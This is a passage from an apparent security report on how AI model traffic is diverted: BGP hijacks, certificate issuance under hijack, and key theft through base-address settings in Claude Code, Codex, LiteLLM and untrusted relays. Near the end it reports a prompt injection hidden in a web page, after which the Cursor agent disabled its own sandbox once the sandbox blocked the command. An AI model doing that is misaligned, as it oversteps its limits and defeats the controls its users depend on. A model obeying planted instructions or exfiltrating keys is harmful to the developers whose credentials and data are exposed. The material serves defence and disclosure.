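The forged path included NexonHost's number, which ASPA could check. In a series of hijacks in 2026, the hijacker seems to have left their own number out of the path. Cloudflare's *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (2026) examines an announcement from 13 April for 90.98.0.0/15, a block belonging to the French telecoms company Orange. Starting at the origin, the path ran from an unused Orange number through two Mexican companies to Gcore, a large hosting network. It would be odd for an unused French network to buy transit in Mexico, and the traffic went to a network connected to Gcore in Chicago without passing through Mexico. Cloudflare concludes that everything before Gcore in the path was invented.

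The defence is to check the first AS number in the path. An operator who sets up a BGP connection enters the neighbour's AS number, and every announcement from that neighbour should begin its path with that number. If it doesn't, somebody has altered the path and the router should drop the route. Only the hijacker's direct neighbour can make this check. Arelion, the next network after Gcore, enforces it, but the path it received correctly began with Gcore's number.

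Cloudflare argues that ASPA can't help when the hijacker has removed everything except the origin from the path. This is true for the hijacker's neighbour and the neighbour's customers, but under the counting rule, the neighbour's providers and peers could still reject the route if the victim has signed a list that omits the neighbour. The August 2026 version of the ASPA procedure also includes the first-AS check, so a network that follows it in full applies both checks.

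Cloudflare tested whether networks check the first number in a route's path by announcing test prefixes with the wrong one to 14 Tier 1 networks, the backbone networks that reach the whole internet without buying transit. Seven dropped the routes, including Cogent, Arelion and AT&T, while the other seven, including Verizon, NTT and Lumen, accepted them. Most of those that accepted them use Juniper routers, on which the check is off by default, whereas it is on by default on Cisco, Arista and Huawei routers. The check has to stay off for some connections at internet exchanges, where a shared server passes on members' routes without adding its own number. Cloudflare had hoped to run the test continuously and on more networks, but some routers respond to a malformed path by dropping the whole connection, which would have disrupted real traffic.

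### Signing every hop

BGPsec, an extension of BGP, goes further than any of these checks by having each network sign the announcement together with the number of the neighbour it is sending it to. The next network can then verify that the announcement took the path it lists. The August attacker could not have produced Hetzner's signature on an announcement of a /24 addressed to NexonHost.

Hardly anyone uses BGPsec. In 2022, Gilad and colleagues listed its absence among the conditions for a forged-origin attack and noted that a growing number of large networks met those conditions. One reason is the processing BGPsec requires, since a router has to verify a signature for every network in a path and add its own. ROAs and ASPAs leave the cryptography to a separate computer, and Bruijnzeels (2026) notes in *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification* that they work with modest routers.

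Early adopters of BGPsec also gain little. The chain of signatures breaks at the first network that doesn't take part. As long as most networks send unsigned announcements, every network has to accept them, including an attacker's. BGPsec doesn't stop route leaks either, because every signature on a leaked route is genuine.

### How much of the internet takes part

ROAs now cover most internet routes and addresses. In October 2026, IPinfo found that 70% of routes were Valid, up from 54% a year earlier. IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026) shows that 65.0% of addresses were in Valid routes on 28 September, up from 53.1%. Another 34.9% had no ROA, and 0.08% were in Invalid routes. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation from the North American registry ARIN, gives figures of about 62% to 66% for April from a US government monitor, and attributes the growth to outreach and to requirements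 from service providers.

China accounts for much of the latest rise. The share of its addresses in Valid routes went from 3.7% to 83.0% in a year. A rough calculation from IPinfo's figures attributes about seven of the twelve percentage points gained worldwide to China. The United States has 59% of all unprotected addresses. Nearly half of those belong to government networks, and the Department of Defense alone has 283.78 million addresses, none of them in Valid routes. Without the department, 62% of US addresses would be in Valid routes instead of 48%. Few people send model queries to those addresses, so the gap matters less for AI traffic than its size suggests.

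These figures count a prefix as protected if a ROA covers it, even if the ROA isn't strict. Hetzner's /16 therefore counted as protected throughout the hijack, and the attacker's /24 did too for about 22 hours. Enforcement is also less certain than coverage. Ipregistry states that most large transit providers drop Invalid routes, and Invalid routes typically don't spread far, which supports this claim.

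ASPA is at a much earlier stage. RIPE's registry opened its signing page on 26 November 2025, and members had created more than 1,000 lists within six months, according to *Six Months of ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026). ARIN and APNIC followed in 2026, and APNIC expects the other two registries to follow by the end of the year. *Coordinating ASPA Publication* (Snijders, 2026) reports about 2,400 lists worldwide in July. By 2 September, 2,543 networks had a list, or 2.89% of those on the internet. The procedure was still a draft in August, although the working group behind it had reached consensus.

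Bruijnzeels tested 700,000 recorded paths against the lists that existed in June. For 93.7% of them, no network on the way to the backbone had signed a list. Another 5.5% were Unknown, 0.2% Valid and 0.5% Invalid. Some Invalid paths are legitimate. At a RIPE meeting, the venue's network lost a legitimate route because two networks had left Hurricane Electric off their lists. They had treated it as a peer, but it was providing them with transit for newer-style (IPv6) addresses. Bruijnzeels advises operators not to sign a list unless they will maintain it. It is unclear how many networks reject Invalid paths, but APNIC describes the observed level as low.

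### ROAs at cloud and AI companies

Amazon Web Services learned about loose ROAs before Hetzner did, when hijackers attacked Celer Bridge in 2022. The service was on Amazon's addresses, and Amazon's ROAs allowed several origins and any block size from a /10 to a /24. Madory reports that Amazon now matches its ROAs exactly to its routes, as Cloudflare and the US internet provider Comcast already did in 2022. IPinfo still counts 24.66 million addresses of US hosting and cloud companies outside Valid routes, about 4% of all US addresses outside them.

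There appears to be no published comparison of AI developers' ROAs, but anyone can look up a prefix in RIPE's public database with a single query. It is useful to compare the ROA's maximum length with the blocks the company announces. Anthropic's 160.79.104.0/23, for example, consists of two /24s. If the company announces only the /23 and its ROA permits nothing smaller, a forged announcement for either half is Invalid. If the ROA permits a /24, a hijacker can do what the August attacker did.

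A company that runs its model on rented cloud servers usually can't correct the ROA itself, because the cloud provider holds the IP addresses. In August, for example, only Hetzner could have tightened the ROA for the addresses Softaculous was using.

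## Do domain names and certificates still prove which server has answered?

A company that rents its servers still controls its domain names and their certificates. Once a false route has spread, a client has to rely mostly on these to tell the real server from an impostor.

### What a certificate check establishes

When a client connects over TLS, the server sends a certificate containing a domain name, a public key and a certificate authority's signature over both. The server also signs data from the new connection with the matching private key. If both signatures are valid and the name matches the one the client is connecting to, this shows that the server holds that private key and that some certificate authority once decided that whoever requested the certificate controlled the name.

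The client doesn't learn who runs the server. It may be run by a company that carries the model provider's traffic and legitimately holds a key from the provider, or by an impostor who has satisfied a certificate authority. Client software trusts dozens of these authorities, and by default any of them can issue a certificate for any name. Ullrich (2026) points out in *SANS Stormcast Wednesday, September 2nd, 2026* that TLS is usually the second line of defence against a hijack. However, anyone who controls a website can now get a certificate for it from almost any public authority. The authority tests for control by checking that its messages reach the applicant, so the result is only as reliable as the DNS lookup and the network route those messages follow.

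### Changing the answer to a lookup

Most users rely on a resolver, a DNS server that looks up domain names for them. It queries the domain's authoritative servers, which hold the domain's records and often belong to a DNS hosting company. The domain's owner designates those servers through a registrar, the company that registered the name.

An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so that a resolver can verify that they are genuine and unaltered. The resolver starts from the public key of the DNS root, as Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* (2026) explains. The root zone contains a signed record that identifies the key of .com, .com contains one for example.com, and so on. DNSSEC protects a domain only if the owner signs it and the resolver checks the signatures. According to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*, about 99% of measured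 users in Ghana have resolvers that can check signatures, but the country's .gh domain is unsigned, so there is no chain to check for the names under it.

| Where the attacker changes the answer | Does DNSSEC stop it? | Can the attacker also get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar account | No, because the attacker can replace the domain's signing key too | Yes, because certificate authorities get the same false answers |
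| Account at the DNS host | Usually not, because many hosts sign whatever the account contains | Yes |
| Path to the authoritative servers | Yes, if the domain is signed and the resolver checks | Yes, if the false answers reach the authority's test points and the domain is unsigned |
| The user's resolver | Only if the user's own machine checks signatures | No, because certificate authorities use other resolvers |
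| The user's machine | No | No, but an intruder with full control can make the machine trust a false authority |

For a model endpoint, the last column matters most. A resolver that returns a false address sends the query to a server without a valid certificate, and a coding agent that checks certificates stops there. Someone who takes over the provider's registrar account gets past both DNSSEC and TLS, and testing from different places won't expose this because the false records look the same from everywhere.

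A hijack can also affect the resolver's own address. On 27 June 2024, a Brazilian internet provider announced 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public resolver, and more than 300 networks in 70 countries were affected to some degree, according to Qrator Labs' *Why BGP hijacking still threatens global networks* (2025). The announcement was Invalid under Cloudflare's ROA, but at least one backbone network accepted it. The traffic disappeared. If the provider had answered the lookups, it could have sent those users to any server it chose, though that server would not have had a valid certificate for the site they wanted.

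DNSSEC also creates new failures. The root was due to change its signing key on 11 October 2026, for the second time in DNSSEC's history. Root.cz warned that a resolver without the new key would fail to verify signed domains, and its users would get errors when they tried to reach those domains.

### The 2018 hijack of Amazon's DNS service

The 2018 attackers changed answers on the path to the authoritative servers. According to the network monitoring company Kentik, their target was myetherwallet.com, a website for managing cryptocurrency. The diversion lasted about two hours, according to *BGP Hijacking Explained*.

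The attackers had not obtained a valid certificate, which DeepStrike, a security testing company, calls an elementary error. The browser's warning alerted some visitors, but many clicked past it and lost their money. A program such as a coding agent normally has no option to override a failed certificate check. If the site's owner had signed the domain with DNSSEC, visitors whose resolvers checked signatures would have been protected.

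The missing certificate is little reassurance, because the attackers could probably have got one. They already controlled the answers to lookups for the domain, and most certificate authorities at the time checked control of a domain from only one location.

### Where a hijack enters automated issuance

Let's Encrypt and most other public authorities issue certificates automatically. Cloudflare's *使用多域控制器验证确保证书颁发安全* (2019) goes through the usual procedure:

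1. The applicant creates a key pair and asks for a certificate for a domain name.
2. The authority specifies a file with a random name. Its content includes a value tied to the applicant's account.
3. The applicant puts the file on the domain's web server.
4. The authority looks up the domain name and fetches the file over plain HTTP.
5. If the content is right, the authority signs the certificate.

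The hijack takes effect at step 4. In August 2026, the lookup returned Softaculous's correct address, but the request for the file followed the false route to the attacker's machine. In a hijack like the one in 2018, the lookup itself returns the attacker's address. Encrypting the request wouldn't solve this, because a new website doesn't yet have a certificate to identify itself. The account value doesn't help either, because the attacker applies from their own account. Applicants can instead put the random value in a DNS record, in which case the attacker has to divert or change the DNS answers.

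In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, researchers at Princeton University report using hijacked routes to get certificates for their own domains from all five of the largest certificate authorities. They also examined the domains in 1.8 million certificates and found that 72% were in address blocks larger than a /24, where an attacker can announce a smaller block.

### Testing from several places

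This research led to MPIC, the defence that failed to stop the Virtualizor attacker. The authority tests from several places and issues the certificate only if enough of the tests get the right answer. Let's Encrypt introduced MPIC in February 2020. According to *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, it rejected legitimate applicants about as rarely as testing from one place.

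The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made MPIC compulsory with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). The ballot's stated aim is to stop hijackers who announce an address block the same size as the victim's. Such a hijack diverts traffic from only some networks, so tests from different places give different results. The ballot leaves hijacks that spread worldwide to routing defences such as RPKI.

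The text of the rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, requires one primary test point and a growing number of remote ones, all at least 500 kilometres apart. The test points may not share stored DNS answers, because an attacker who corrupted a shared store could deceive them all.

| From | Remote points required | Remote points that may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
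| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 1 |

A certificate authority that uses six or more remote points may issue a certificate even if two of them disagree. Since March 2026, the remote points that agree must also be spread across the regions of at least two internet address registries.

When the Virtualizor attacker applied for a certificate, Let's Encrypt checked control of a domain from a primary point and four remote points. The attacker had to pass the checks from the primary point and at least three of the remote points. The forged /24 had no competing route, so a check could reach Softaculous only from a network that hadn't received the false route or had rejected it. Madory concludes that the attacker controlled the whole quorum.

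A rough calculation shows that this took little luck. If each test point had an independent 72% chance of following the false route, which is the share of networks that Softaculous measured while a wave was active, the chance of passing in one attempt was 0.72 × (0.72⁴ + 4 × 0.72³ × 0.28), or about 49%. Real test points aren't independent, and those in well-connected data centres may have been more likely than average to receive the route. The rule also sets no limit on attempts. Retrying helps only if the route has changed since the last attempt, and this route changed constantly.

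The timing suggests that the attacker may have needed this. Ipregistry reports that the certificate appeared in the public certificate logs at 21:30:29, 33 minutes after the first false announcement. Virtualizor's readings show one network following the false route at 21:10 and 21:20, and 214 at 21:30. Those readings are unreliable when a route is so unstable, so the timing is only a hint.

Everywan rightly cautions that nobody has published how the attacker passed the test, and that the explanation is based on how far the route spread. A record should exist, because the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require a certificate authority to log the result from each test point, and how many agreed, for every name in a request.

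### The response from Let's Encrypt

Softaculous reported the certificate for revocation, according to Private DevOps (2026), and Ipregistry states that Let's Encrypt has since revoked it. Revocation doesn't protect anyone who has already installed the update, and the industry's rules don't require client software to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

Let's Encrypt seems to have published no account of the case, and its incident list had no entry for it as of 23 September. That may be because the authority broke no rule. Its tests ran as required but gave the wrong result. On 15 October, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced that it planned to go from four remote points to six on 10 November. It cited protection against BGP attacks and the December requirement, and did not mention the hijack.

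The change will probably do little against a hijack of this kind. With six remote points, the rule tolerates two disagreements, so the attacker must deceive the primary point and at least four of the six. On the same rough assumptions, the attacker's chance of passing rises from 49% to 56%. If the hijack reaches only 30% of networks, the chance falls slightly, from 2.5% to 2.1%. Let's Encrypt may apply a stricter quorum than the rule requires, and new points in different networks help more than this calculation suggests.

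A strict ROA at Hetzner would have helped more, but that also depends on whether the test points send their traffic through networks that reject Invalid routes. The rule recommends this but doesn't require it.

### Limiting who can obtain a certificate

A domain's owner can publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, a DNS entry that lists which authorities may issue certificates for the domain. Authorities have had to obey the basic version of CAA since September 2017. A record naming only Let's Encrypt would not have protected Softaculous, because the attacker used Let's Encrypt.

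An extended record can also specify which customer account may apply for a certificate and which kinds of test the authority may use. Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on TLS, gives an example that permits one Let's Encrypt account and only the DNS test. Let's Encrypt already enforces such records. In a forum thread, *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, a user reports that Let's Encrypt refused an application from an account that the domain's record didn't name.

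An account limit would therefore very likely have stopped the Virtualizor certificate, provided Softaculous's authoritative DNS servers were outside the hijacked block. The certificate authority reads the CAA record through DNS, so if those servers were inside the block, the attacker could have answered that no record existed. The limit mostly adds administrative work, because the owner has to update the record before changing accounts or authorities. If they forget, the next renewal fails.

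Soon after the KLAYswap theft, Le Bihan (2022) proposed limits on validation methods in *Protection against BGP hijacking*, on a Mozilla mailing list. Since February 2026, Google's Chrome has required certificate authorities that use the standard protocol for automated issuance to support the extended records, according to Red Sift (2026). CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) extends this requirement to all public authorities from 15 March 2027. One of the 26 members who voted opposed it.

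The DNS test helps only if a CAA record permits no other test. Otherwise, an attacker can choose to pass the check with a file on a web server, even if the domain's owner always uses the DNS test. With such a record, the August attacker would have had to forge DNS answers as well. If Softaculous had also signed its domains with DNSSEC, those forgeries would have failed, even with the authoritative servers inside the hijacked block. Certera's *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates* explains that certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures on signed domains since March 2026, both when they test control and when they read CAA records.

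Together, these settings would have prevented the certificate from being issued, however far the false route had spread. That makes them the best value of the measures here for a company that runs a model endpoint. But they concentrate the risk in DNS. The program that renews certificates needs permission to edit DNS records, and an attacker who steals that permission may be able to redirect the domain. Faulty DNS signatures prevent renewal and make the domain unreachable for users whose resolvers check them.

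### Limiting what a false certificate can do

With pinning, client software accepts only a certificate or public key recorded in it beforehand. Pinning would not have prevented the attacker's Virtualizor certificate from being issued, but the update program would have rejected it because its key was different from the recorded one. Customers who logged in to the billing site with a browser would still have been exposed.

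A pinned certificate goes out of date quickly. The maximum certificate term falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027, according to SwissSign's *CA/Browser Forum Updates*, so a pinned certificate would need replacing at least three times a year. An owner can instead keep the same key through renewals and pin the key, preferably with a spare. If the key is lost and there is no spare, every client stops working until somebody updates the client. This is especially awkward for an update program that needs the connection to download its own fix.

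For software updates, Ipregistry recommends signing the packages and pinning the signing key, which also protects against a compromised download server. A model's answers are new each time and usually unsigned, so pinning has to apply to the connection instead. This suits a company that runs both the clients and the model server, but pinning another company's API is risky because the provider may change keys without notice.

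With a client certificate, the client uses its own private key to prove its identity to the server. Client certificates would not have stopped the impostor from obtaining or using the Virtualizor certificate, because it could accept any client and hand over the malicious package. They offer partial protection for a model endpoint. The client's private key never leaves its machine, and its signature is valid only for that one connection, so an impostor can't steal a reusable credential or pass the query on to the real provider in the client's name. But the impostor can still read the query and invent an answer. Most of the benefit disappears if the client also sends an ordinary API key and the provider accepts that key alone. The company also has to issue, renew and cancel a certificate for every machine.

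A private link carries traffic from a company's network to a cloud provider without crossing the public internet, so a false public route can't divert it. Separate links would have been impractical for Virtualizor's customers, who ran servers at many different hosts. They also wouldn't have stopped the certificate from being issued, because the certificate authority's tests would still have travelled over the public internet. A private link is a reasonable expense for a company that sends many queries to a model in one cloud, but the domain name lookup must return the private address, or the queries will go over the public internet without warning.

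Routes over private links can also be wrong. *How some Let's Encrypt renewal failures pointed to an AWS traffic hijacking* describes a website whose certificate renewals began to fail at the remote test points. The owner traced the failures to a false route for the website's address, which another party had injected through Direct Connect, Amazon's private link service. The false route affected only traffic from inside Amazon's cloud. MPIC worked as intended, because the test points got different results. The case is also a good reason to use TLS inside a private link.

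### Model servers without TLS

Ollama and several similar programs for running open-weight models serve plain HTTP unless the operator puts an encrypting proxy in front of them. That is fine when the client is on the same machine. Across the internet, anyone who controls a network on the path can read the queries, the answers and any API key, even without redirection. Anyone who diverts the traffic can also answer in the server's place, as the impostor mining pool did.

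When a client connects over plain HTTP, strict ROAs and DNSSEC make a diversion less likely, but the client can't recognise one when it happens. Requiring an API key keeps casual strangers off the server, but the key travels unencrypted. Forwarding clients from the HTTP address to an encrypted one comes too late, because the client has already sent its key and first query.

The usual remedy is to put a web server with an ordinary certificate in front of the model. A company that controls both ends can instead use a virtual private network such as WireGuard, in which each side stores the other's public key. This involves no certificate authority, so deceiving one, as the August attacker did, would not help an attacker. A certificate that the company signs itself is just as good if the clients pin it. However, people often turn off certificate checks to stop the errors that self-signed certificates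 cause. The traffic is then still encrypted, but an impostor may be receiving it.

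## How can a changed setting send queries to the wrong server?

Certificates and signed DNS records help a client reach the server named in its settings. If an attacker changes the name, the same checks help the client reach the attacker's server.

### The base address

In most programs that query a model, one setting, the base address, determines which server receives the queries. In Claude Code it is ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it is openai_base_url. Users can have good reasons to change it. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* mentions a company that sends its queries through a relay, and a project whose data has to stay in a particular region. A client that refused every address except the provider's would shut out many business customers.

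An attacker who can change the setting needs only their own domain with an ordinary certificate, not a false route or somebody else's certificate. According to Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026), Claude Code sends every request to the address in the setting without asking again.

### The Claude Code flaw

Claude Code reads its settings from several places, including a file inside the project folder. Programmers usually share a project as a repository, a folder with a record of every change, so anyone who copies the repository also gets the settings file. This gives a whole team the same settings, but anyone who can add files to the repository can change them for everybody.

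Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe in *Caught in the Hook* how they found the flaw. They wanted to see what Claude Code sends to Anthropic, so they set the base address to a recording program on their own machine. Requests arrived before they had answered the prompt asking whether they trusted the folder. The requests seemed to include file names from the repository and descriptions of recent changes, and every one carried the full API key in readable form.

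A settings file in a stranger's repository could set the same address. For a victim, events would have gone in this order:

1. The developer copies the repository and starts Claude Code in it.
2. Claude Code reads the settings file and adopts the address in it.
3. It sends its first requests, with the developer's API key, to that address.
4. The trust prompt appears.

A cautious developer who declined at step 4 had already lost the key.

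Check Point reported this flaw to Anthropic on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. Claude Code now makes no API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21852 on 21 January 2026, and Check Point published its account on 25 February. *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists 2.0.65 as the fixed version and notes that users with automatic updates already had it. Neither Check Point nor NVD mentions anyone using the flaw to steal a key.

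GitHub scored the flaw at 5.3 out of 10, or medium. This seems low, because the score assumes no harm to any system beyond the vulnerable one. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a thief with a stolen key could reach colleagues' files as well as run up charges. Anthropic's customers can store files in a shared Workspace, and any key issued for the Workspace gives access to them because they belong to the Workspace. Anthropic didn't allow downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got round this by having Claude make a copy they could download. A thief could also delete the team's files or add false ones. Giving each project its own Workspace would limit the damage.

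### Similar cases

Codex had a very similar flaw. On 16 January 2026, the AI security company Mindgard found that a settings file in a repository could redirect all of Codex's API traffic. It reported the flaw to OpenAI the same day and published *OpenAI Codex CLI Model Provider Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) four days later. In a previous flaw, Codex version 0.23.0 and earlier loaded project files without asking the user and ran any commands they contained, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026).

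Other attackers have distributed altered copies of the agent. Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker* describes a package, published on 1 April 2026, that posed as Claude Code. The package changed the base address to a phishing server and collected phone numbers and passwords through a fake login. Other packages, from April and May, relayed all traffic meant for Anthropic through a tunnel to another server. They also downloaded a certificate for an extra certificate authority. If the program accepts that authority, a certificate with the correct server name no longer proves that the server is genuine.

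### The same change inside a relay

LiteLLM is an open-source relay that many companies run themselves. Its settings contain a base address for each model, which determines where the relay forwards queries. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that a single relay can hold keys for every provider it uses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. If someone changes a stored address, every employee's queries for that model go to the new server. The employees' own settings are still correct, and their TLS connections to the relay are still valid.

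An attacker may not need to be an administrator to change the setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* summarises two LiteLLM flaws that Check Point published in October 2026. One was a missing permission check that let anyone with an account change the running relay's configuration. The other let an attacker redirect the relay's outgoing requests and obtain the provider keys. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* covers other flaws that could turn an ordinary user into an administrator, with control over the answers that pass through the relay.

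LiteLLM also had a weakness that exposed keys without any lasting change to its settings. A caller could put a base address in the request itself, and LiteLLM would attach its stored key and send the request and key to that address. Version 1.44.8 added a check meant to block this, after a researcher disclosed the flaw in September 2024. But Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the check examined only the outermost fields of a request. An address nested one level deeper got through, for example in the function that tests a connection to a model. Zenity Labs could still extract a key from version 1.82.0, but not from 1.83.14, released on 27 April 2026.

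OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a flaw, published on 2 September, that again let any logged-in user redirect a call and receive the operator's key. The earlier checks had missed some sensitive fields and some of the places where a caller could put them. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 contain the fix, and OffSeq had no evidence of attacks as of 1 December. After three rounds of flaws and fixes, blocking particular fields looks like the wrong approach. It would be safer for the relay to attach a stored key only when the call is going to the destination stored with that key.

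Attackers have tried the older version. Zenity Labs set up decoy relays and recorded 2,721 such requests from 21 internet addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. Of these, 2,704 used the connection test to request the relay's master key, which controls the relay. One automated tool probably sent them, since they all carried the same false browser label and each address was active for only one day, typically sending exactly 159 requests.

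As written, the requests would have gained the attackers little, because they worked only on relays that had no master key or still used the example key from LiteLLM's documentation, which the attackers already knew. But the same method can extract the provider keys stored beside the master key, which are worth stealing. Decoys can't show how many real relays leaked a key. Only one of the 2,721 requests tried to store a false address permanently, and that address pointed back to the relay's own machine. In this sample, at least, the attackers wanted credentials and had little interest in reading queries. Whoever planted malicious code in LiteLLM's own releases in March and October 2026 also sought credentials (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

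### What each defence covers

| Defence | Address changed in a project file | Address changed in the user's own settings | Fake copy of the agent | Address changed inside a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for trust before any network request | Helps if the user declines | No help | No help | No help |
| Ignore endpoint settings in project files | Prevents it | No help | No help | No help |
| Lock the setting centrally | Prevents it | Prevents it, unless the attacker can alter the central setting | No help | No help |
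| Bind the key to its endpoint | Protects the key but not the queries | Protects the key but not the queries | No help, because the fake can use the key itself | Protects the provider's key if the relay enforces it |
| Review changes to settings | Helps if the review comes before anyone opens the project | Little help | No help | Helps if the relay records changes |

#### Trust prompts

Anthropic's fix for CVE-2026-21852 relies on the user's answer to the trust prompt. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, whose team found ways for a malicious project to read a developer's other files, thinks such prompts are useless. He argues in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an agent barely works in a folder its user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This slightly overstates the case for key theft, because a developer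 who declines the prompt now keeps the key. But most people who copy a repository intend to work on it and will probably accept.

The companies treat a user's acceptance of the trust prompt as broad consent. Anthropic and Microsoft both cited the prompt when they declined Weizman's reports. PromptArmor looked into a report that a project's settings could run code in Codex, and found it had been answered with the argument that the user was already accepting the risk.

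The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that once a user trusts a folder, that trust covers whatever they later load into it, including other branches (parallel versions of the project). A stranger can therefore propose a change that contains new settings to a trusted project, and those settings take effect when a developer switches to that branch to look at it. The researcher demonstrated this with settings that start outside tools. If the same rule applies to the base address, the developer would get no new warning about a change to that either.

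A better prompt would show the new address and reappear whenever that address changed. Even that wouldn't help an agent running in an automated build, where nobody is there to answer.

#### Ignoring project files

According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores base addresses and provider settings in project files, even in a project the user has trusted, so people have to put them in their own settings file. Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, says the purpose is to prevent redirection and credential theft. Of the five defences, this one probably gives the most protection for the inconvenience it causes. It works however careless the user is, and its only drawback is that a team with its own relay must distribute the address some other way.

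It doesn't stop a trusted project from running commands on the developer's machine, and such a command could rewrite the user's own settings file. The agent might also do this if someone tricks it. In one of Forever Security's tests, a web page contained a hidden command for Cursor, another coding agent. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack needed the user to approve the command with a keypress and didn't work every time. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

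#### Central settings

An employer can fix the base address on every machine so that neither a project file nor the user's own settings can override it. But if the locked setting is stored in an ordinary file, an attacker who can write to that file can change the address. Vaughan compares Codex's system-wide file with the layer affected by another flaw, CVE-2026-35603, and explains that requirements delivered from OpenAI's cloud take precedence even if somebody has tampered with the file. An attacker would then have to break into the company's administrator account, but doing so could let them redirect every employee's queries at once.

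Central settings don't reach contractors' and employees' private computers, and a fake copy of the agent can ignore them. The company's network can catch some of these cases by enforcing a list of approved destinations.

#### Keys that work in only one place

An ordinary API key works for whoever holds it. A client can reduce the danger by storing the intended address with the key and refusing to send the key anywhere else. The September LiteLLM flaw shows the need for this check because, according to OffSeq, the relay accepted a new destination without clearing the operator's stored key. If the provider supports it, a client can also replace the key with a signature tied to one server. Like a client certificate, such a signature gives an impostor nothing to reuse.

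Short-lived credentials limit the damage only after somebody corrects the false address, because until then the client keeps sending fresh credentials to the attacker. If each credential lasts one hour and the false address goes unnoticed for a week, the attacker has access for the whole week and up to an hour afterwards.

A company with its own relay can give developers keys that work only on that relay, and make the relay reachable only from its internal network. An outsider who steals one of these keys can't use it directly, but none of these measures protects the queries.

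#### Reviewing changes

Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reviewing settings files as strictly as program code. Developers tend to regard these files as background, so a changed address can get through a review that would have caught a suspicious line of code. A reviewer who opens the proposed version with a coding agent may also activate the settings before reading them. It is safer to read the changes on the repository's website first. A project copied from outside may have had no review within the company.

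A relay's settings may not be stored in a repository. For LiteLLM, Zenity Labs recommends an alert for any request from outside the network that reaches an administrative function and contains a base address. That would catch the attempts its decoys recorded, but an insider or someone using a stolen administrator account could still change the address from inside the network. To detect that, the operator would need a separate record of every change to a stored address, preferably kept where the relay's administrators can't edit it.

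## What can the companies that relay queries do with them?

A relay's operator can read or change everything that passes through it. The operator also controls the addresses stored in the relay, which an outsider could change only by exploiting a flaw or using a stolen account.

### Why a relay can read everything

Customers give a relay access to their queries when they enter its address as their endpoint. Because their TLS connection ends at the relay, pinned certificates and client certificates only confirm that the client has reached the chosen relay. The answer also returns through the relay, and *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no provider adds a cryptographic check that would let the client detect changes to the answer.

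A relay may pass a query to another relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, a big commercial relay, and OpenRouter sends the query to a host. Four companies can read and change the query, and the developer has heard of only one of them. If the reseller alters something, the honest companies further along can't tell.

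A relay's operator can also do damage without meaning to. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes relays that limit conversations to a shorter length than the model allows and silently drop whatever exceeds it. With a coding agent, the dropped part might be the user's instruction to leave a certain folder alone.

### The case for relays, and the market in resold access

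Relays are popular because they make it easier to try new models and to keep working when a host fails. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through one address, according to Fu and colleagues, so a developer can try a new model without opening a new account. A relay can also switch to a second host when the first one fails. If two hosts are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, although the relay's own outages then become the main concern.

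Some customers cannot follow advice to buy directly from the provider. Liu and colleagues write that relays are especially common where providers restrict access, charge too much or impose tight quotas. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, complains that Anthropic has been cracking down on people who connect through VPNs and calls a relay their lifeline to the best models.

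The cheapest relays belong to a resale market that often gets its access from dubious sources. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers pooling API keys from many sources and selling access at a large discount. They exploit free trials, send queries through companies' unprotected customer support chatbots, and sometimes pay with stolen credit cards. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also describes account farms, dealers in unused quotas, and services that supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks in the same market. Some of these practices, such as collecting the free credits that Anthropic gives to new accounts, may be legal even where they break a provider's terms. Most resellers run one-api or new-api, which are legitimate open-source relays.

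Relay operators may fund part of the discount by using their customers' data. The same participant on LessWrong says users of these relays understand that operators collect their conversations for distillation, or training another model on the answers. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that operators may have a reason to keep copies other than stealing passwords.

### What 428 relays did with an agent's traffic

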